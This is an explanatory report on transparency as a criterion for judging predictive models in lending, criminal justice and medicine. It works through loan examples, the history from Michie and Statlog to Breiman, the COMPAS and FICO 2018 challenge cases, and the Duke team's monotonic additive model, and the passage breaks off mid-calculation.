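# Transparency as a criterion for judging AI in high-stakes decisions, and the case for models that show their inner workings

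## What do accuracy, computation time and transparency each measure?

A predictive model takes facts about a case and estimates something not yet known, such as whether a borrower will repay, whether a prisoner will reoffend after release, or whether a patient has a disease. Banks, courts and hospitals use these estimates in high-stakes decisions, which can seriously harm a person if they are wrong. For a long time, researchers compared models mainly by how often they were right and how much computing they needed. In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and the historian of science Joanna Radin argued that models used for such decisions should also show people how they arrive at their results, and that this usually causes little or no loss of accuracy.

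### A small loan model

Suppose a bank has records of several thousand past loans. Each record contains facts about the borrower (the *features*) and whether the borrower repaid or defaulted (the *label*). These records are tabular data, which means they are arranged in rows and columns, and each column already has a meaning. The bank sets some records aside as *test data*, and an algorithm searches for a formula that fits the known outcomes in the rest, the *training data*. The formula's *output* for a new applicant is a score, which the bank turns into a yes or a no by choosing a cut-off.

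Say the search produces the following table, and the bank refuses anyone with 3 points or more.

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed a payment in the past year | 3 |
| Debts above half of yearly income | 2 |
| Less than a year in current job | 1 |
| Savings worth three months' income | −1 |

A colleague proposes a cruder method, which is to refuse everyone whose debts exceed half their income and ignore all other information. The bank tries both methods on six of the loans it had put aside (a real test would use hundreds or thousands).

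| Borrower | Missed payment | High debt | New job | Savings | Points | Outcome | Points table | Debt rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | no | no | 5 | defaulted | refuse | refuse |
| Ben | yes | no | yes | no | 4 | repaid | refuse (wrong) | accept |
| Carla | no | yes | yes | no | 3 | defaulted | refuse | refuse |
| Dov | no | yes | no | no | 2 | repaid | accept | refuse (wrong) |
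| Eve | no | no | yes | yes | 0 | repaid | accept | accept |
| Farid | no | no | no | yes | −1 | repaid | accept | accept |

### Accuracy and AUC

Accuracy is the number of correct predictions divided by the number of all predictions. The points table and the debt rule each get five of the six borrowers right, an accuracy of 83%. The points table turns away Ben and the debt rule turns away Dov, both of whom would have repaid. A bank that looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer one model to the other, even though the choice determines whether Ben or Dov gets a loan.

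Two yes-or-no models can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong about that person, so the share of people on whom they disagree cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Here that sum is 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3, and the two models reach it. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, prove a version of this bound and then measure the disagreement in real data. They used records that the news organisation ProPublica had gathered to study COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts consult on bail and parole. Among the simple linear models they fitted, one that was only 1% less accurate than the best disagreed with it on over 17% of people. Across all the models within a small margin of the best (known as the Rashomon set), the prediction for 44% of people depended on which model one picked.

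Similarly accurate models seem to disagree less in other data. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009, and found that similarly accurate models agreed with each other considerably more than in the theoretical worst case. It is also unclear how much the disagreement affects actual decisions, since a judge or a loan officer makes the final decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) points out that researchers have generally not tested this.

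An accuracy figure is only as reliable as the data behind it. A model can fit the quirks of its training data, which is why the bank needed test data. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows a decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, that got 75.7% of its training cases right but only 69.4% of its test cases. The labels can also mislead. Singh and Castillo tested their models on everyone who left a Catalan prison in 2019, and had to wait until 2024 for the five-year follow-up to end. Even then, a return to prison did not always mean a new crime, because courts are slow and some people went back for an offence committed before their first sentence. Singh and Castillo had to turn complex legal rules into a labelling procedure to determine who had reoffended.

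Accuracy also depends on the cut-off. Another common measure, AUC ("area under the curve"), doesn't use one. Google explains it to developers as the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In the loan example, a positive case is a default. Two people defaulted and four repaid, which makes eight pairs. Of the two defaulters, Ana has more points than all four repayers, and Carla has more than three of them but fewer than Ben. The points table therefore ranks seven of the eight pairs correctly, which gives an AUC of 0.875. Random guessing would score about 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1. The debt rule has only two possible outputs, so some pairs tie. If each tie counts as half a correct pair, its AUC is also 0.875. The two models have the same accuracy and the same AUC, but they refuse different people.

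Easy cases inflate AUC. If the bank adds four more borrowers exactly like Farid to the test, the points table orders 15 of 16 pairs correctly and its AUC rises to 0.94, although nothing has changed for Ben or Carla. Rudin and colleagues cite a case from fertility medicine in which a reported AUC was too high for this reason.

### Computation time

Computation time includes training time, or how long the algorithm takes to find the model, and prediction time, or how long the finished model takes to handle one new case. Prediction with the points table takes a few seconds with a pencil.

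Building a model can take a lot of computation time, and interpretable models often take longer than others. If each of the four features may carry any whole number of points from −10 to 10, there are 21⁴, or 194,481, possible tables, and a computer can try them all. With 43 features, as in RisCanvi, the number of possible tables has 57 digits, so the algorithm has to find the best one without checking most of them. Rudin and colleagues reported in 2021 that the leading method for such tables could handle thousands of cases and tens of features within an hour. They considered an hour long because an analyst who changes one requirement has to run the search again.

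Whether computation time matters depends on the use. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that for high-stakes decisions, the time of analysts and computers costs less than a flawed model. That seems right for a bank that retrains its model once a year. The argument is weaker for an organisation with nobody trained to build an interpretable model, a difficulty Rudin concedes.

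### Black boxes, and three things people call transparency

A bank can know a model's accuracy and computation time without knowing how the model reaches its results. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit-scoring models that gave identical predictions for every case in the data, so no accuracy test on those data could distinguish them. Gender influenced one model, while the other relied on variables such as income and tax history.

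Someone has to look inside to tell them apart, and nobody can do that with a black box. Rudin uses the term both for a model too complicated for any human to understand and for a proprietary one, which she called "somebody's secret sauce" in an interview with Quanta Magazine (2023). Complexity and secrecy often occur together, but a model can have one without the other. COMPAS is secret, but Rudin judges from its documentation that it would count as an interpretable model if its owner published it. A large neural network, by contrast, remains a black box even after its owner has published every number in it.

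Suppose the bank replaced its points table with a small neural network. The first layer computes a hundred different weighted sums of the four features and passes each sum through a simple curved function. The second layer does the same with those hundred results, and a last step combines its hundred outputs into one score. Even this network has 10,500 weights, and Wang, Kaushal and Khullar (2020), in *Should health care demand interpretable artificial intelligence or accept "black box" medicine?*, write that deep learning models have millions of parameters. No single weight gives the effect of debt on the score, because that effect depends on all the other features. A clerk with the full list of weights could work out Ben's score on paper and still not know what had counted against him.

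With the points table, Ben can work out for himself why he was refused a loan. He has 3 points for the missed payment and 1 for the new job. Without the missed payment, he would have 1 point and would get the loan. If the bank has confused him with another customer, he can see which line to dispute. Doctors use similar tables. One for sleep apnoea, which Rudin and colleagues reproduce, gives 4 points for being 60 or over, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30 and another 2 if it is at least 40, and subtracts 6 for women. A score above 1 is a positive screen. A 62-year-old woman with hypertension and an index of 31 scores 4 + 4 + 2 − 6 = 4 and may need a clinic test. Without the hypertension, she would score 0.

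Now suppose that the bank promises Ben "transparency". It might mean any of three things:

- It shows him the points table, so that he can see the *workings* of the model that refused him.
- It keeps the neural network and runs a second program, which reports that he would have qualified with, say, $1,000 less debt. This is a *post-hoc explanation*: an account of a black box's output that a separate method produces after training. How closely it matches the network (its fidelity) is a further question.
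- It publishes documents about the system, such as where the training data came from, how the bank tested the model and who is responsible for it. This is *disclosure*.

Official and technical texts often put several of these under one heading. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue for people who assess AI systems, divides transparency into transparency for users and affected persons, transparency for experts, and auditability. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Leblanc, 2023) uses the word only for an understanding of what each parameter and feature does and how they interact. From here on, this report uses *transparency* in a sense close to Leblanc's, to mean that people can see how the model computes its output. It uses separate terms for post-hoc explanation and disclosure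 because a bank can supply both without making the model any less opaque.

Transparency in this sense does not guarantee quality. Rudin and colleagues note that an interpretable model lets its users decide whether to trust it, and may lead them to distrust it. A model's workings also do not reveal everything about the data. Leblanc illustrates this with Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets that yield almost the same fitted line although their plots look very different.

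### Why interpretability has no single measure

An *interpretable model* is one whose makers have constrained its form so that people can follow its actual computation. Accuracy and AUC each have a formula, but nobody has one for interpretability, and Rudin thinks there cannot be one because the useful constraints depend on the domain. For tabular data they usually include *sparsity*, the use of few features, rules or terms, since people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. Sparsity is the wrong goal for photographs, because a classifier that used only a handful of pixels would make no sense to anyone.

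Even in lending, a model with fewer terms is not always clearer. Rudin and colleagues suggest that a lender may do better with several small models, such as one for the length of the credit history and one for past defaults, and a larger model that combines them. Their reason is that people resist an explanation that seems too simple for its subject. Leblanc goes further and calls interpretability an opinion. Two people can study the same model and form different ideas of how it works, and no calculation will settle which of them has understood it.

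Designers can also relax the limits on a model's form gradually. The points table is an *additive model*, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, with every contribution a small whole number. A more flexible additive model gives each feature a curve. Risk might then rise slowly with debt up to some level and steeply after that, and the bank could still plot the curve and read off how much Ben's debts contributed. Such a model cannot make debt count for more among people who have also missed a payment unless the designer adds a term for that pair of features.

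Rudin describes a spectrum that runs from models that let people see how all the variables act jointly to models under some light constraint. The usual example of such a constraint is monotonicity, which means that as one feature rises, the output may move in only one direction. Lenders have practical reasons to want this, and *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) objects to several standard methods because they cannot accommodate the monotonicity constraints of FICO, the American credit-scoring company. Singh and Castillo imposed monotonicity on their prison models so that progress in rehabilitation could never raise a person's score. Their models were also short point tables that staff could read in full. A model made of hundreds of decision trees can obey the same constraint and still be too complex for anyone to follow. If the bank used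 one, Ben would know that his missed payment could not have helped him, but not whether it was why the bank refused him the loan.

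## How did transparency come to be demanded, and is it now the main criterion?

Officials could read the first statistical models for parole decisions. In 1928, the American sociologist Ernest Burgess drew up a table to predict who would violate parole, and anyone could add up a prisoner's score by hand. According to Rudin, being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant" counted against a man. The table was crude and probably unfair, but people who saw it could object to it. Transparency became a separate requirement once computers did the arithmetic. Before that, nobody had to list it, because officials had no use for a model they could not follow.

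### Comprehensibility on the early lists

The British AI researcher Donald Michie made transparency a criterion for judging machine learning in 1988, when he proposed three grades of learner. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) restates them. A *weak* learner makes better predictions as it receives more data. A *strong* learner also puts what it has learned into symbols, such as written rules. An *ultra-strong* learner does this well enough that a user who studies its rules then performs better than one who has studied only the data.

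In the loan example, the small neural network is a weak learner and the method that produced the points table is a strong one. To find out whether that method is ultra-strong, the bank would have to show the table to one group of loan officers, show a second group only the past loans, and see which group spots new defaulters better. Such an experiment on people takes far more time and money than running a model on test data.

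The first successful experiment of this kind came thirty years later, when Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues tested people on a concept defined by relations between things (*Ultra-strong machine learning*, 2018). According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), the participants could not reliably work out the concept from examples, but when given a definition that a program had learned, they could apply it to new cases.

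Michie also helped to edit *Machine Learning, Neural and Statistical Classification* (Michie, Spiegelhalter and Taylor, 1994), the main report on Statlog, a European Community project that ran about 20 classification methods on about 20 data sets. In one chapter, the statistician R. J. Henery names four concerns for anyone who builds a classifier: accuracy, speed, comprehensibility and the time needed to learn. He was willing to trade them against each other. For reading postcodes, he writes, a classifier that is right 90% of the time may be preferable to one that is right 95% of the time if it is a hundred times faster.

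He gives two reasons for wanting comprehensibility. People who apply a rule by hand make mistakes if they don't understand it, and operators ignore a system they don't believe. His example of the second is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where, he says, automatic devices correctly recommended a shutdown and the operators did not act on it. Both reasons concern the person who uses the model, not the borrower or prisoner whose case it decides. This is the largest difference between the comprehensibility sought in 1994 and what Rudin and others later asked for.

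Statlog also measured the four concerns very unequally. Its test software recorded error rates and running times in a standard form, but for interpretability the editors printed marks from 1 to 5, and they warned that some entries in their table rested on users' impressions of particular programs. Most decision trees got a 5. Logistic regression, which yields a formula with one coefficient per feature, got a 3, and neural networks trained in the usual way got a 1. The nearest-neighbour method, which gives a new case the label of the most similar case on record, also got a 1. It came first on data sets such as those for recognising objects, but the editors remarked that its explanatory power might be called very small.

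### How accuracy came to stand almost alone

Six years later, *A Comparison of Prediction Accuracy, Complexity, and Training Time* (Lim, Loh and Shih, 2000) compared 33 algorithms by error rate and training time. Its only measure of comprehensibility was the number of leaves, the end points of the flow chart, which it counted for the 22 algorithms that produced decision trees. This is a sensible way to compare trees, and it showed that C4.5, a popular program, tended to grow trees with twice as many leaves as two of its closest rivals. But it doesn't apply to the other eleven methods, so nobody could use it to decide whether a large tree is easier to follow than a small neural network.

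Later, even the word "complexity" no longer referred to how hard a model was for people to read. *A comparative analysis of classification algorithms in data mining* uses it to mean the processor time a classifier consumes, and assumes that an analyst chooses a model mainly for its accuracy.

Muggleton and colleagues argue that definitions of machine learning in the 1990s kept accuracy and dropped comprehensibility because only accuracy was easy to measure. They cite the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, whose textbook definition says that a program learns if its performance at a task, by some measure, improves with experience. That definition allows a measure of how well people understand the result, but in practice researchers measured accuracy. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning – A Brief History, State-of-the-Art and Challenges*, describe the same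 imbalance decades later and attribute it to the lack of a known correct explanation against which others can be compared.

There was also a principled case for putting accuracy first, which the statistician Leo Breiman made in *Statistical Modeling* (2001). He divided his profession into two cultures. One starts by assuming a process that generated the data. A lender in this culture might assume that each extra $1,000 of debt raises the odds of default by a fixed percentage, and then estimate that percentage. The other treats the process as unknown and looks for any function that predicts well. Breiman thought that statisticians had committed almost entirely to the first, and that this had led them to irrelevant theory and questionable conclusions. His objection also has force against transparency, because a formula that assumes the wrong process misdescribes how the data arose, even if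 everyone can read it.

Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave random forests, his own method of combining the votes of many trees, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. He advised analysts to aim for accuracy first and try to understand the model afterwards, as post-hoc explanation also does. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that the conflict he saw between accuracy and simplicity does not hold in general, and that he was writing 25 years before today's computers.

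Competitions then ranked programs publicly by accuracy. In the ImageNet challenge, which began in 2010, teams trained programs to name the objects in photographs, and the organisers ranked the entries by their errors on images whose labels they had withheld. A deep neural network won by a wide margin in 2012. Leaderboards like this have helped researchers find out which methods work, since every team takes the same test and can't choose one that flatters its program. They also reward any gain in accuracy, even if the program is hard to understand.

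The Statlog editors had already seen a problem with this kind of contest. They called their own exercise "somewhat contrived" because they had handed out fixed data sets, whereas in a real application the person building the classifier repeatedly consults a subject expert. Rudin worked this way early in her career, when she helped New York's power company predict which manholes would catch fire or explode. She told Quanta Magazine that one of the models relied on the number of neutral cables. The company's engineers said that neutral cables should not matter, which led to the discovery of a flaw in the database. In a contest, every entrant would have had the same flawed data and no reason to look for the flaw. Rudin says that at the time she knew nothing about interpretability, because nobody taught it.

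Researchers never entirely lost interest in comprehensibility. Molnar and colleagues trace interpretable models back to the linear regressions of the early nineteenth century and point out that work on rules and decision trees continued throughout. Even Breiman's random forests came with a built-in measure of how much each feature mattered. But researchers no longer expected a new method to be comprehensible before they would take it seriously.

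### Why the demand returned

Interest in transparency revived a few years after deep networks began to win competitions. Molnar and colleagues date the revival to around 2015, based on Google searches and the number of papers using the terms "interpretable machine learning" or "explainable AI". Rudin says work on explaining black boxes began around 2017. Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, added to the discussion.

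DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, was one of the largest early sponsors of explainable AI and announced a programme on it in 2016. DARPA wanted methods that would keep the accuracy of modern machine learning while letting users understand and appropriately trust the results. Its call for proposals included a chart that showed learning methods becoming less accurate as they became easier to explain. Rudin objects that the chart was not based on data and that its axes had no units. She also asks which methods one would compare, since the gap between a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 and a neural network from 2018 would partly reflect 34 years of progress in computing.

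Her criticism of the chart is fair, but the programme invited proposals for interpretable models as well as for ways to explain opaque ones. It funded work on explanation while presenting accuracy and explainability as a trade-off. Researchers who accepted that trade-off had good reason to keep the black box and work on explaining it.

### COMPAS and the typing errors

The public argument drew more on particular failures than on research programmes. The most famous case is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a proprietary score that US courts consult under a paid licence. Experts designed it from surveys and their own knowledge, without a standard machine-learning algorithm.

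According to Rudin, the calculation needs more than 130 factors, which staff have to enter into a survey. Suppose they get each entry wrong 1% of the time, and that errors are independent. The chance that all 130 entries are right is then 0.99¹³⁰, or about 0.27, so about 73% of forms would contain at least one error. The table below shows the results for shorter forms and for more careful staff.

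| Number of entries | Forms with an error, at 1% per entry | Forms with an error, at 0.1% per entry |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (the loan table) | 4% | 0.4% |
| 6 | 6% | 0.6% |
| 43 (the Catalan prison tool RisCanvi) | 35% | 4% |
| 130 | 73% | 12% |

The 1% is an assumption, and an error in the form need not change the score or the decision. The number 130 is also in dispute. Equivant, the company that sells COMPAS, told critics in 2018 that its recidivism score uses only six inputs, and that most of the survey is used to assess what help a person needs. If so, the chance of an error that could affect the score is closer to 6% than to 73%. But a prisoner who finds a mistake on his form cannot check whether the score uses that entry, or how much the mistake raised his score. Rudin writes that typing errors have sometimes determined bail decisions, and that some people consider this procedurally unfair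 because two people with identical records can receive different decisions by chance.

Secrecy and length are separate faults here. If the company published a form with 130 entries, staff would make just as many errors, but prisoners and their lawyers could find the ones that matter. A secret form with three entries would contain few errors, but nobody outside could correct them. Rudin wants to fix both faults and points to a list of three rules that predicts arrests about as accurately as COMPAS does.

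The COMPAS recidivism score leaves out the seriousness of the current offence, which judges are instructed to consider alongside the score. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know it is left out. A judge who assumes the score includes it may give it too little weight. Even a judge who knows it is missing has no scale for adding it to the score. With a points table, judges could see that it is missing and how much the other items count.

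### Bad air and a word on an X-ray

The case for transparency also drew on a failure during the 2018 California wildfires, when Google displayed air-quality estimates from BreezoMeter, a company with a proprietary machine-learning model. Rudin reports that the model rated the air "good – ideal air quality for outdoor activities" while several other models rated it dangerously bad and people found their cars covered in ash. She adds that the US Environmental Protection Agency's free index would have given a reliable result.

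People noticed the error without seeing inside the model, since they could compare its forecast with others or look outside. But because the model was secret, nobody outside the company could find out why it had failed or whether it would fail again. The case is therefore better evidence that transparency helps people fix errors than that it helps them notice errors. A fully published model might also have made the same mistake.

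An accuracy test can miss the kind of error found in the X-ray case. John Zech and colleagues trained a neural network on chest X-rays and noticed that it was picking up the word "portable", which was printed on some of the images to show the type of machine used. Hospitals tend to use portable machines for patients who are too ill to go to the radiology department, so the word is a clue that someone is seriously ill. A network that uses this clue can score well on test images from the same hospital, because they contain it too, but its accuracy may drop sharply at another hospital that labels its images differently or has bought new equipment.

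Rudin cites the case as an argument against black boxes, but she concedes that "even an explainable model" would have revealed the problem. A post-hoc explanation may be good enough for finding a crude flaw like this, but it is a weaker basis for telling a particular patient or prisoner why a model gave its result.

Rudin also connects the three cases through incentives. A company that sells predictions earns money from a complicated, secret model, but it does not bear the harm when a wrong score lengthens someone's prison sentence. She compares this with the credit-rating agencies that priced mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison suggests why buyers might have to ask for transparency before sellers will provide it.

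### Has transparency become the main criterion?

The best evidence that transparency is now the main criterion comes from statements of principle. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, collected 84 documents from companies, governments and other organisations. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, more than any other principle, followed by justice or fairness in 68. These counts don't establish that transparency is the main criterion, because a document that names ten principles counts once towards each, regardless of which would take priority in a conflict. The documents also used the word "transparency" for explainability, interpretability and various kinds of communication and disclosure.

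Influential research papers from the same period emphasized performance and efficiency far more than transparency. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019, and noted which qualities each paper used to justify its work. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers and efficiency in 84%, and these are close to the old measures of accuracy and computation time. Values connected with users' rights, such as transparency to users, were rare. The sample stops in 2019 and includes only highly cited papers, so it would miss both a later change and a smaller field that had already changed.

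Later reviews suggest that the change since then has been partial. *From Explainable to Interactive AI* (Raees, Meijerink and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research on how people and AI systems work together. It found that most studies in that field still focus on assessing explanations, an advance on early studies, which looked only at a model's performance. For AI in general, however, it concludes that people still judge success largely by performance figures. The review also found that recent work on giving users an active role concentrates on low-risk areas such as education, leisure and sport, and neglects healthcare and security. If research on transparency follows the same pattern, it is scarcest in high-stakes areas.

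The lack of an agreed measure is another obstacle. McCormack and Bendechache (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, looked for ways to measure the seven principles that an expert group advising the European Commission set out in 2019. Their search started with 971 papers, and 63 publications contributed to the results. Fairness had the most developed measures. For the other six principles, including transparency, they could mostly offer only starting points. They treat transparency and explainable AI as a single principle, which also covers documenting decisions.

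Muggleton and colleagues attribute what happened in the 1990s to the lack of a measure of transparency, which gives some reason to doubt that the current demand for it will last. An organisation can write "at least 90% accurate" into a contract and check it, but it has no such test for "transparent". Sparsity can serve as a partial test for tabular data, and a buyer can demand to see the formula. Neither requires a universal measure, so the lack of one is a poor reason for a court to buy a risk score without requiring transparency.

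Regulators and courts have in practice accepted opaque models. Quanta Magazine reported in 2023 that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised at least 581 AI models for use in medical decisions, nearly 400 of them to help radiologists find abnormalities, and that many of the 581 were black boxes. A model could therefore be authorised without being transparent, though the agency may still have considered transparency. In criminal justice, Rudin wrote that the evidence for simple models had not slowed the move towards proprietary ones.

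Transparency has not replaced accuracy as the main criterion for most of the people who build, buy or approve predictive models. It has come closest to doing so in ethics guidelines, which mention transparency more often than anything else, and in a research community that has grown quickly since about 2015. Even there, much of the interest is in post-hoc explanation. Rudin told Quanta that people used to yell at her after her talks, insisting that careful testing was enough, and that now they tell her they are working on interpretable models too. But she also said that the researchers who explain black boxes were still "ruling the land", because it is easier to poke at a black box than to replace it. Michie's highest grade also remains an aspiration. In August 2026, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* was still arguing that programs that do scientific research should aim for it.

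## What did Rudin and Radin argue from the 2018 credit-scoring contest?

People often buy or approve opaque models because they expect them to be more accurate. Rudin and Radin challenged that expectation in their 2019 essay *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* The essay drew on a competition that FICO ran in 2018 with real loan data. Rudin was on a Duke University team that entered it. Data Skeptic, a podcast that interviewed her about the essay, introduced the subject by asking whether anyone can be sure that no simpler, equally valid solution exists.

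### The argument in steps

Rudin gives the reasoning in full in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models*. It comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. People should be able to see the actual workings of a model used for a high-stakes decision, unless there is a good reason to do without this.
2. The usual reason for doing without it is the belief that black boxes predict better.
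3. Often nobody has tested that belief on the problem at hand.
4. In the 2018 contest, several teams did test it, and it was false.

Rudin and Radin concluded that anyone who wants to use a black box for a high-stakes decision must justify that choice, and that better prediction counts as a justification only once someone has checked that the black box does predict better.

The first premise is a value judgement, which no contest can confirm. The third rests on Rudin's observation that researchers who expect an interpretable model to do worse don't try to build one, so they never find out whether they were wrong. The fourth is a single case, which shows that the belief that interpretable models do worse can be false but not that it usually is. The weaker claim is enough to support the conclusion, which is that a check is needed, not that black boxes should be forbidden. Rudin allows that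 some field might need a black box for high-stakes decisions, although she had not come across such a field in her own work.

Rudin proposes two possible rules for putting the conclusion into practice. The stricter rule would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker rule would require an organisation that introduces a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task. The stricter rule is hard to apply because a company cannot prove that no such interpretable model exists. It can only say that it looked and found none, and a company that profits from a secret model has little reason to look hard. The weaker rule at least produces a published figure that others can try to beat, if they can get the data.

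A well-known defence of black boxes takes the second premise for granted. In February 2020, as *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* recounts, the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton asked Twitter users to imagine that they had cancer and had to choose between a human surgeon who cures 80% of patients and an AI surgeon that cures 90% but cannot explain how it works. He asked whether they wanted the AI surgeon to be illegal. The AI researcher Kate Crawford replied by asking about the other 10%, who might mostly be people missing from the training data. One can also object that Hinton left out a third option, a surgeon that cures 90% and whose workings patients can see. Whether such an option exists is a factual question, which the contest let researchers investigate for loans.

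### What FICO asked for

FICO (2018) announced its Explainable Machine Learning Challenge in April 2018, with Berkeley, Oxford and MIT among its partners. The company said it wanted to help eliminate the "black box" nature of machine learning, because the algorithms could not satisfy regulators or customers without explanations.

The data came from homeowners who had applied for a home equity line of credit, which lets them borrow against the value of their house. There were 10,459 anonymised applications, according to *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021), each with 23 features from credit records, such as the average age of the applicant's accounts and the percentage of accounts never paid late. The label was "bad" if the borrower had fallen 90 or more days behind at any point in the first 24 months. Predicting "bad" for everyone would have been right 52.2% of the time, because that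 was the share of bad cases.

Accounts of the instructions differ. In its entry paper, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, the Duke team writes that FICO wanted an explainable model, with explanations of both the whole model and single predictions, and that the model had to be monotonic in several features. It adds that the guidelines did not necessarily require the model itself to be interpretable. Rudin goes further in her article, writing that FICO instructed entrants to create a black box and explain it afterwards, and that the organisers had not expected anyone to be able to build an interpretable model.

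FICO's own statements differ on whether the contest required a black box. According to its announcement of the winners, participants had to create models with both high accuracy and explainability. According to a post from the company's blog, which the trade site insideARM republished, they had to create a black box and explain it. That post refers readers to an article about the Duke entry, so its writer may have taken the description from there. The announcement's account seems more likely, because IBM submitted an interpretable model and won.

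Drawing on a presentation by FICO, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM (2021) describe in *AI Explainability 360* how FICO picked the winner. Data scientists who knew the field saw each entry's explanations but not the model's predictions, which they had to work out. Accuracy counted for 70% of the score and speed for 30%. FICO did not disclose the scores.

A model that people can apply by hand has an obvious advantage in such a test. But *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) objects that FICO's published wording did not require good explanations, since an opaque algorithm that made accurate predictions might have been enough. The objection depends on what entrants could submit, because a so-called explanation that revealed the answer would have scored very well.

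### The two rules that won

IBM Research won the main prize. NYU Tandon's *Summer Undergraduate Research Students Score Big in the FICO Challenge* confirms this and reports that two undergraduates and a professor from New York University came second. The Duke team received a separate prize, the FICO Recognition Award. Rudin's article mentions only this award, so a reader could easily mistake it for first place.

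IBM's entry was also interpretable, and much shorter than Duke's. *TED* (2018) prints it in full. If an applicant meets all the conditions in either row, the model predicts that they will repay. Otherwise, it predicts "bad".

| | Satisfactory accounts | External Risk Estimate | Revolving credit in use (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 23 or more | 70 or more | 63 or less |
| Rule 2 | 22 or fewer | 76 or more | 78 or less |

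The External Risk Estimate combines several markers of risk into one number, with higher values for safer borrowers. The rules came from a method that Dash, Günlük and Wei (2018) designed to balance accuracy against simplicity, described in *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation*. The method measures complexity by counting one for each rule and one for each condition, so IBM's model, with two rules of three conditions each, has a complexity of 2 × (1 + 3) = 8. The analyst sets a limit on total complexity, and the program searches for the rules that make the fewest errors within it, with an extra penalty when several rules wrongly accept the same person.

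Anyone can test these rules on made-up applicants, and one result is odd. An applicant with an estimate of 80 who uses 70% of her revolving credit passes under rule 2 if she has 22 satisfactory accounts. If she opens one more account and pays it on time, she no longer qualifies for rule 2 and uses too much credit for rule 1, so the model predicts that she will default. If FICO's monotonicity requirement covered the number of satisfactory accounts, the winning entry broke it. A bank that could see the rules would find this quickly and could decide whether to change them.

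Arya and colleagues put the accuracy of the two rules at 72%, against about 74% for the best of any model.

### How Duke's model works

The Duke team preferred an additive model because it considered rules a poor fit for the data, in which most features are numbers on a continuous scale. It sorted the 23 features into ten *subscales*, each containing one to four related features. One subscale, for instance, covers the length of the credit history and contains the ages of the oldest and newest accounts and the average age of all accounts. Each subscale produces a probability of default, and a final step combines the ten probabilities.

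Lenders already knew this design. In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) point out that FICO builds its own scores from five categories. Past payments count for 35%, the amount a person owes for 30% and the age of the credit record for 15%, while recently opened credit and the variety of credit types count for 10% each. Chen and colleagues are the same six people who entered the contest, and their later paper describes the model in more detail.

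The calculation starts by turning each feature into points with *step functions*, which jump at fixed thresholds and stay flat in between. For a feature x whose higher values should mean lower risk, the points are

f(x) = β₁·[x < θ₁] + β₂·[x < θ₂] + … + β_L·[x < θ_L] + β₀

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The thresholds θ are the values that best separate defaulters from other borrowers in the training data. The coefficients β₁ to β_L cannot be negative, which guarantees monotonicity. When x rises past a threshold, one bracket changes from 1 to 0 and the model stops adding its coefficient, so the points either stay the same or fall. The model adds β₀ to the points of everyone whose x is known. β₀ can be negative because it shifts all of their points equally.

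The model then adds up the points within a subscale and turns the sum into a probability:

r_k = σ(b_k + sum of f(x) over the features in subscale k), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is called a sigmoid. It turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and turns 0 into exactly 0.5. The constant b_k, the *intercept*, sets the subscale's starting level. In the last step, the model takes a weighted sum of the ten probabilities and applies the sigmoid again:

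r = σ(b + α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + … + α₁₀r₁₀)

The weights α may not be negative either, so a higher risk on any subscale can never lower the final risk.

This model has the same form as a two-layer neural network, but its features are connected differently. In the bank's small network, every sum in the first layer mixed all the features and had no meaning of its own. Here each feature feeds only one subscale, which has a name and gives a probability that a loan officer can read. Features can affect each other's contribution to the final sum only if they share a subscale. This happens because the sigmoid flattens out, so one more late payment adds little if the subscale's risk estimate is already 95%.

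### One applicant, step by step

Suppose that Ben applies for a line of credit and has an External Risk Estimate of 33. This feature has a subscale to itself, with thresholds at 64, 71, 76 and 81. Ben is below all four, so he collects every coefficient:

0.782 + 0.748 + 0.595 + 0.768 − 1.094 = 1.799 points

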